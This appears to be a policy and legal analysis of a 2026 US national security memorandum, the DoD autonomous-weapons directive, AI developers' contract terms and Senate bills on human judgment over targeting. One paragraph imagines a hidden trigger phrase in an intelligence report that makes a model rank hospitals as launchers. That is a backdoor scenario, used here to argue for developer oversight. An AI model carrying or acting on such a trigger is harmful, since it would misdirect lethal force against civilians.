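Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as does Breaking Defense. The administration probably intends to use it that way, but section 2 does not mention usage policies. A company that forbids a use on paper but cannot technically prevent it does not have the capability that section 2(c) describes. DoD would instead have to argue that the restriction was one of the "unnecessary barriers" to rapid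 deployment that another part of section 2 tells agencies to remove.

Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using. Agencies must report these exceptions to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

There is a good case for the ban on disabling systems. A unit that relies on a model to sort incoming drones could lose people if a supplier cut off access during an attack because of a dispute, a classifier's false alarm or a hacker inside the company. A president who misuses military AI can also be voted out, unlike the head of a software company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises the demand as no "kill switches", with termination of the contract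 as the backstop.

The rule against unapproved changes also helps keep test results valid. If a developer updates a model after testing, the measured error rates may no longer hold, and an officer could be relying on a system that nobody in DoD has evaluated. A cautious developer should want the government to know about every significant change. The memorandum also directs agencies to adopt systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

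The main objection to the memorandum is about who would do that monitoring. The memorandum reduces the power of the company, the only party to the contract that does not answer to DoD, and does not assign the monitoring to any other outsider. It relies instead on agencies including a department whose Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

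A developer may also have an urgent reason to stop a model. Suppose its engineers find that a hidden phrase in an intelligence report makes the model rank hospitals as launchers. Under section 2(c), they would have to persuade an official to approve a shutdown or a fix while the headquarters kept using the list. Officials would probably agree quickly once they understood the problem, but the memorandum sets no deadline and lists no contact.

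The ban on kill switches is easier to defend than the termination rule. A supplier should not be able to stop a weapon during a battle, but it can raise concerns about the four strikes without interfering with the system. Under section 3(b), if a company raised such concerns two or three times, DoD might call this a pattern. DoD could reduce that risk by letting cleared company staff report suspected breaches to the inspector general and agreeing in the contract that such reports would never count towards termination.

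## What happens to these terms when the directive or the law changes?

If DoD rewrites Directive 3000.09, the new text could change what OpenAI's contract forbids without anyone amending the contract. Anthropic's limit would stay the same because it does not depend on the directive. President Trump ordered a rewrite on June 5, 2026, in section 3(a) of NSPM-11. That same month, senators proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If the proposal became law, DoD could no longer delete the phrase, though it would still largely decide what the phrase means.

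### Has DoD updated the directive?

NSPM-11 gave DoD 90 days, until September 3, to finish a new version of the directive. As of December 6, 2026, DoD did not appear to have published one. The latest public text is still the one from January 2023, with its wording on human judgment, definitions and senior review unchanged. DoD may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not released. Congress would probably hear of a new version before the public, since DoD must notify the defence committees of any change.

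DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that NSPM-11 requires annual reviews of the directive "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Republican Senator Mike Rounds predicts that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. A company whose terms follow DoD policy may have to check every year what it has agreed to.

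The update could make the rules stricter or looser. Just Security wants DoD to keep the directive's structure and clarify where AI agents fit, and CSIS wants the directive to cover targeting software. But NSPM-11 also directs agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, which suggests looser rules. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That offers some reassurance about malfunctions, but a drone can reliably hit every lorry of its target type without anyone having judged whether a particular lorry should be attacked.

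Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He assumed that the new directive would cover such recommendations, although the 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapon systems. He also asked who in DoD was working to reduce civilian harm from decision-support software. Several other questions were about allies. The United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in a host country if an autonomous weapon killed civilians there, so an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident.

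Gallego wanted answers by June 26. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. The NOTUS article also quotes a DoD official who said the department ensures that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," citing Directive 3000.09. The directive contains no such rule, so the official made much the same mistake as the army colonel in 2021. The official also said that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This establishes who is responsible for a bad recommendation but doesn't explain how DoD will prevent one.

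### Does a dated reference freeze the 2023 standard?

OpenAI's contract cites the version of DoD Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so DoD must keep using the models in line with those standards even if they change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, wrote on X that OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

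Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published wording does not freeze the law. They point out that the contract gives DoD the models for "all lawful purposes", and that its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither phrase has a date. The next sentence, which is about testing, does have one, but they read that sentence as a description of the directive rather than a promise to keep following it.

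Their other arguments come from case law:

- **Courts judge lawfulness when a party performs the contract, not when it signs.** In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the old promise.
- **A government cannot sign away its power to make law.** Mississippi chartered a lottery company in 1867 and banned lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court upheld the ban.
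- **Parties who want to freeze the law use a special clause.** Some international investment agreements contain a "freezing" or "stabilization" clause, which fixes the law as of the signing date. Such clauses would be pointless if "applicable law" already had that meaning.

The argument from the contract's wording is the strongest. The cases on lawfulness and legislative power help less because they concern new laws that forbade what an old contract had promised. An updated directive would more likely do the opposite and loosen a rule after DoD had agreed to follow the stricter version. DoD could normally keep that agreement without breaking the new directive, since a contract may forbid things that the law and DoD policy allow.

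One case that Howard and Versweyveld cite gives OpenAI some support. In United States v. Winstar (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. They cite the case because the new law applied despite the promise, but the government was still liable to the institutions for breach of contract. A clear promise from DoD to keep the 2023 standard might therefore let OpenAI recover damages, even if no court would order DoD to honour it.

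OpenAI could also argue that the date must have been included for a reason. Evidence that DoD understood the contract the same way would help that argument, but Mulligan's reply describes only what OpenAI intended. Howard and Versweyveld accept that an unpublished clause might freeze the standard, though they would expect OpenAI to have published the language that best supported its case.

Two U.S. Senate bills from June 2026 make this choice explicit. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), introduced by Adam Schiff, refers to DoD's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later change by DoD would not affect the bill's meaning. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, cites several DoD directives and adds "or successor directive", so its meaning would change with them. The published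 part of OpenAI's contract includes neither kind of wording.

Howard and Versweyveld quote another lawyer, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who similarly noted that DoD can "change its own policies whenever it wants". The 2023 directive states on its first page that it cancels the 2012 version. If the update cancels the 2023 version in the same way, OpenAI's contract will cite a directive that no longer binds anyone inside DoD.

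### One use under the old directive and an amended one

Suppose DoD builds small armed boats that operate without a crew, similar to the autonomous armed jet skis that Just Security describes Project Whiplash as an effort to create. An officer sends ten boats into a strait with orders to sink any fast attack craft of a certain model. An OpenAI model in a distant data centre compares radar and camera data, identifies the vessels that match, and sends their positions to the boats, which attack without anyone approving the individual targets.

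Under the 2023 directive, a model of vessel is too general to be a "specific target group". The boats and the software that directs them would be an autonomous weapon, and DoD would need senior approval before fielding it. If DoD fielded the weapon as semi-autonomous to avoid the review, DoD would break the rule that an operator must control target selection.

If the updated directive changed one definition, so that a specific target group could include every vessel of a named model inside a marked area, the officer's order would count as selecting the targets. The boats would then be classed as semi-autonomous, and DoD could send them out without senior review.

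If Howard and Versweyveld are right, OpenAI's clause changes with the directive. No DoD policy requires more human control than the officer has already exercised, so the clause does not stop the model from picking out the vessels.

If OpenAI is right, the old definition still applies to its models, and DoD could not use them to choose the vessels unless senior officials had approved the boats as an autonomous weapon. But freezing the standard would only require a DoD review of the weapon, not ban it, and the new directive might have abolished that review for weapons like this one.

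Anthropic's limit would forbid using the boats under either directive, because no person chose the vessels. Under Google's reported clause, DoD could cite the new directive as evidence that one order for the whole strait was "appropriate" oversight.

If the new directive were stricter, OpenAI might prefer its critics' reading, in which the clause follows current policy. If the directive required an operator to confirm each vessel, a clause read that way would automatically forbid the boats' attacks, while one tied to the old directive would not.

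### Where do the bills in Congress stand?

A statute would be harder to undo than a directive. DoD could not drop a statutory requirement in an annual review, and the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth set up in January can waive only "non-statutory requirements". A statute would also affect every supplier at once, because no company's "any lawful use" terms would cover a use that broke it.

The law is most likely to change through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's sections on AI largely follow the Coons-Reed bill. Coons and Reed are Democrats, but the Republican majority accepted their language into the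 draft.

The bill has moved slowly since then. On July 14, a vote to advance it towards debate in the full Senate failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House had passed its own version by late July, according to Ioanes (2026) in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, which covers another part of the bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

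As of December 6, no final text appeared to be public. Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass this one in some form. But negotiators could weaken or remove the sections on AI, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

| Proposal | Does it define human judgment? | Does it cover decision support? | Who would decide whether DoD complied? |
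|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Partly, by listing features a system must have | It covers military AI, but its reach over targeting software is uncertain | DoD reviewers and testers, for systems |
| Coons-Reed bill | By the risk if the system fails | Probably, though one exemption makes this uncertain | One DoD official, for systems; nobody, for individual strikes |
| HALO Act | By requiring one commander's "discretion, judgment, and control" | Yes, if the software is part of a weapon system | Three DoD officials, before development; its rule on records names no judge for strikes |

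The House text is harder to compare on these points. Part of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would have DoD keep a central record of test facilities and allow it to set up regional test hubs. These measures could improve the evidence about a weapon's reliability, but they do not address how much judgment a person must exercise.

### Would the Senate's language define judgment?

The directive requires designers to build systems that allow human judgment. The Senate committee's bill would require DoD to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger, because an officer's approval of every target without looking would no longer meet the requirement. The bill would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*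 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces this language to Senator Mark Kelly.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's bill would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. DoD would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. An inspector could check these requirements, but not whether human judgment was "appropriate". However, NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. A system could have a stop button and perfect records even if its operator had only two seconds to consider each target.

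Qualifiers could weaken even the concrete requirements. A very similarly worded bill published by the U.S. Congress requires these features only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires supervision and a means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". DoD could design a munition to work without a radio link and then argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design.

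The Coons-Reed bill tries to define levels of judgment but defines levels of risk instead. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The bill requires no more of the person in charge of a Level 2 weapon than of the person in charge of a Level 1 weapon. Almost any armed drone would be at Level 2, which does not specify how long the operator should look at a target or what to check.

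AI that is not a weapon reaches Level 2 if it uses certain protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect DoD's ability to carry out the system's mission. A model that ranks targets would probably qualify under the second criterion, but that criterion covers harm to the mission, even though the main danger may be to civilians.

### Would they cover a model that recommends targets?

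The Coons-Reed bill would extend the review to any "artificial intelligence capability" that DoD develops or fields. The bill does not define that term, but an ordinary reading would include a language model that ranks suspected missile launchers. Reviewers would have to check that the design lets "commanders, operators, and analysts" exercise appropriate judgment, whereas the directive mentions only commanders and operators. Adding analysts makes sense because they may be the only people who examine the evidence before a commander receives a target.

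Like the directive, the bill exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". If this exemption applies to the ranking model, it removes much of what the bill just added. However, the bill describes its exemptions as categories of "autonomous weapon systems", and a ranking model that is not a weapon would not belong to any of them. On that reading, the model still needs the review. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by stating that the exemption does not cover software that nominates targets. The committee's bill largely follows Coons-Reed, so it may have the same problem.

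The HALO Act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It would subject many weapons that are now exempt from senior review to a similar process, including semi-autonomous ones that only suggest targets to an operator. But the requirement would apply only if the software is part of a weapon system, so DoD could avoid it by treating a headquarters server and a missile battery as separate systems.

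The HALO Act also widens the definition of an autonomous weapon with two small changes of wording. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves, while the bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Read literally, the bill would count a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a gunner as autonomous, because the missile engages the tank without further help. The same missile would also fit the bill's definition of semi-autonomous. This overlap might do little practical harm, because the main requirements apply to both kinds of weapon if they use AI to propose or attack targets. But it would confuse a debate in which these words already have several meanings.

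Some of the bill's narrower rules would settle cases that the directive leaves open. A drone that lost contact with its operator could attack only targets that an operator had already selected, much as the 2012 directive required. A swarm without its link could pursue the tanks it had been tracking, but could not look for others of the same model. The system would also have to show operators the quality of the data behind its output. That might help with a file as old as the one on the school in Minab, although CNN's sources said that officials in that case had ignored warnings they could already see.

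### Who would rule on a particular strike?

The Coons-Reed bill would give the reviews mainly to one official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The directive requires three officials to agree, but the bill leaves out the Under Secretary for Policy and would only have the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff consulted before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is currently Emil Michael, who also oversees DoD's chief AI office.

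The bill improves on the directive by making each approval expire after three years. It also requires reviews of weapons that were exempt under the old process, unless one of the bill's own exemptions covers them. The directive exempts supervised defences against sudden attacks only from the senior review, but the bill would also exempt them from the duty to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate judgment. A separate ban on using autonomous weapons for lethal force without such judgment would still apply.

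The Secretary could exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer than supervised alternatives. Any of the congressional defence committees could block the exemption before DoD used the weapon by objecting within 30 days. A court might not uphold this power, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress cannot normally veto executive decisions without passing a law.

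The HALO Act focuses on who is accountable. It would require DoD to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. This would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Nobody could then blame the software for a bad strike. But that officer may be a general with hundreds of targets to approve in a day, who would probably approve them as a class and leave individual decisions to others.

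Its requirement for records is more useful. DoD would have to record operators' actions, the target data and the system's logic in enough detail for someone to check compliance afterwards. In the example of the four strike orders, an investigator could then find out whether the duty officer had pressed anything. The requirement does not specify who would check compliance, and it does not give the company that supplied the model a right to see the records.

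If OpenAI's clause follows the law as it changes, the HALO Act would strengthen it considerably. The clause applies wherever the law "requires human control", and the bill would require a commander to exercise control. The Senate committee's phrase, "human judgment", would strengthen the clause less, because DoD could argue, as American diplomats have in Geneva, that judgment does not mean control.
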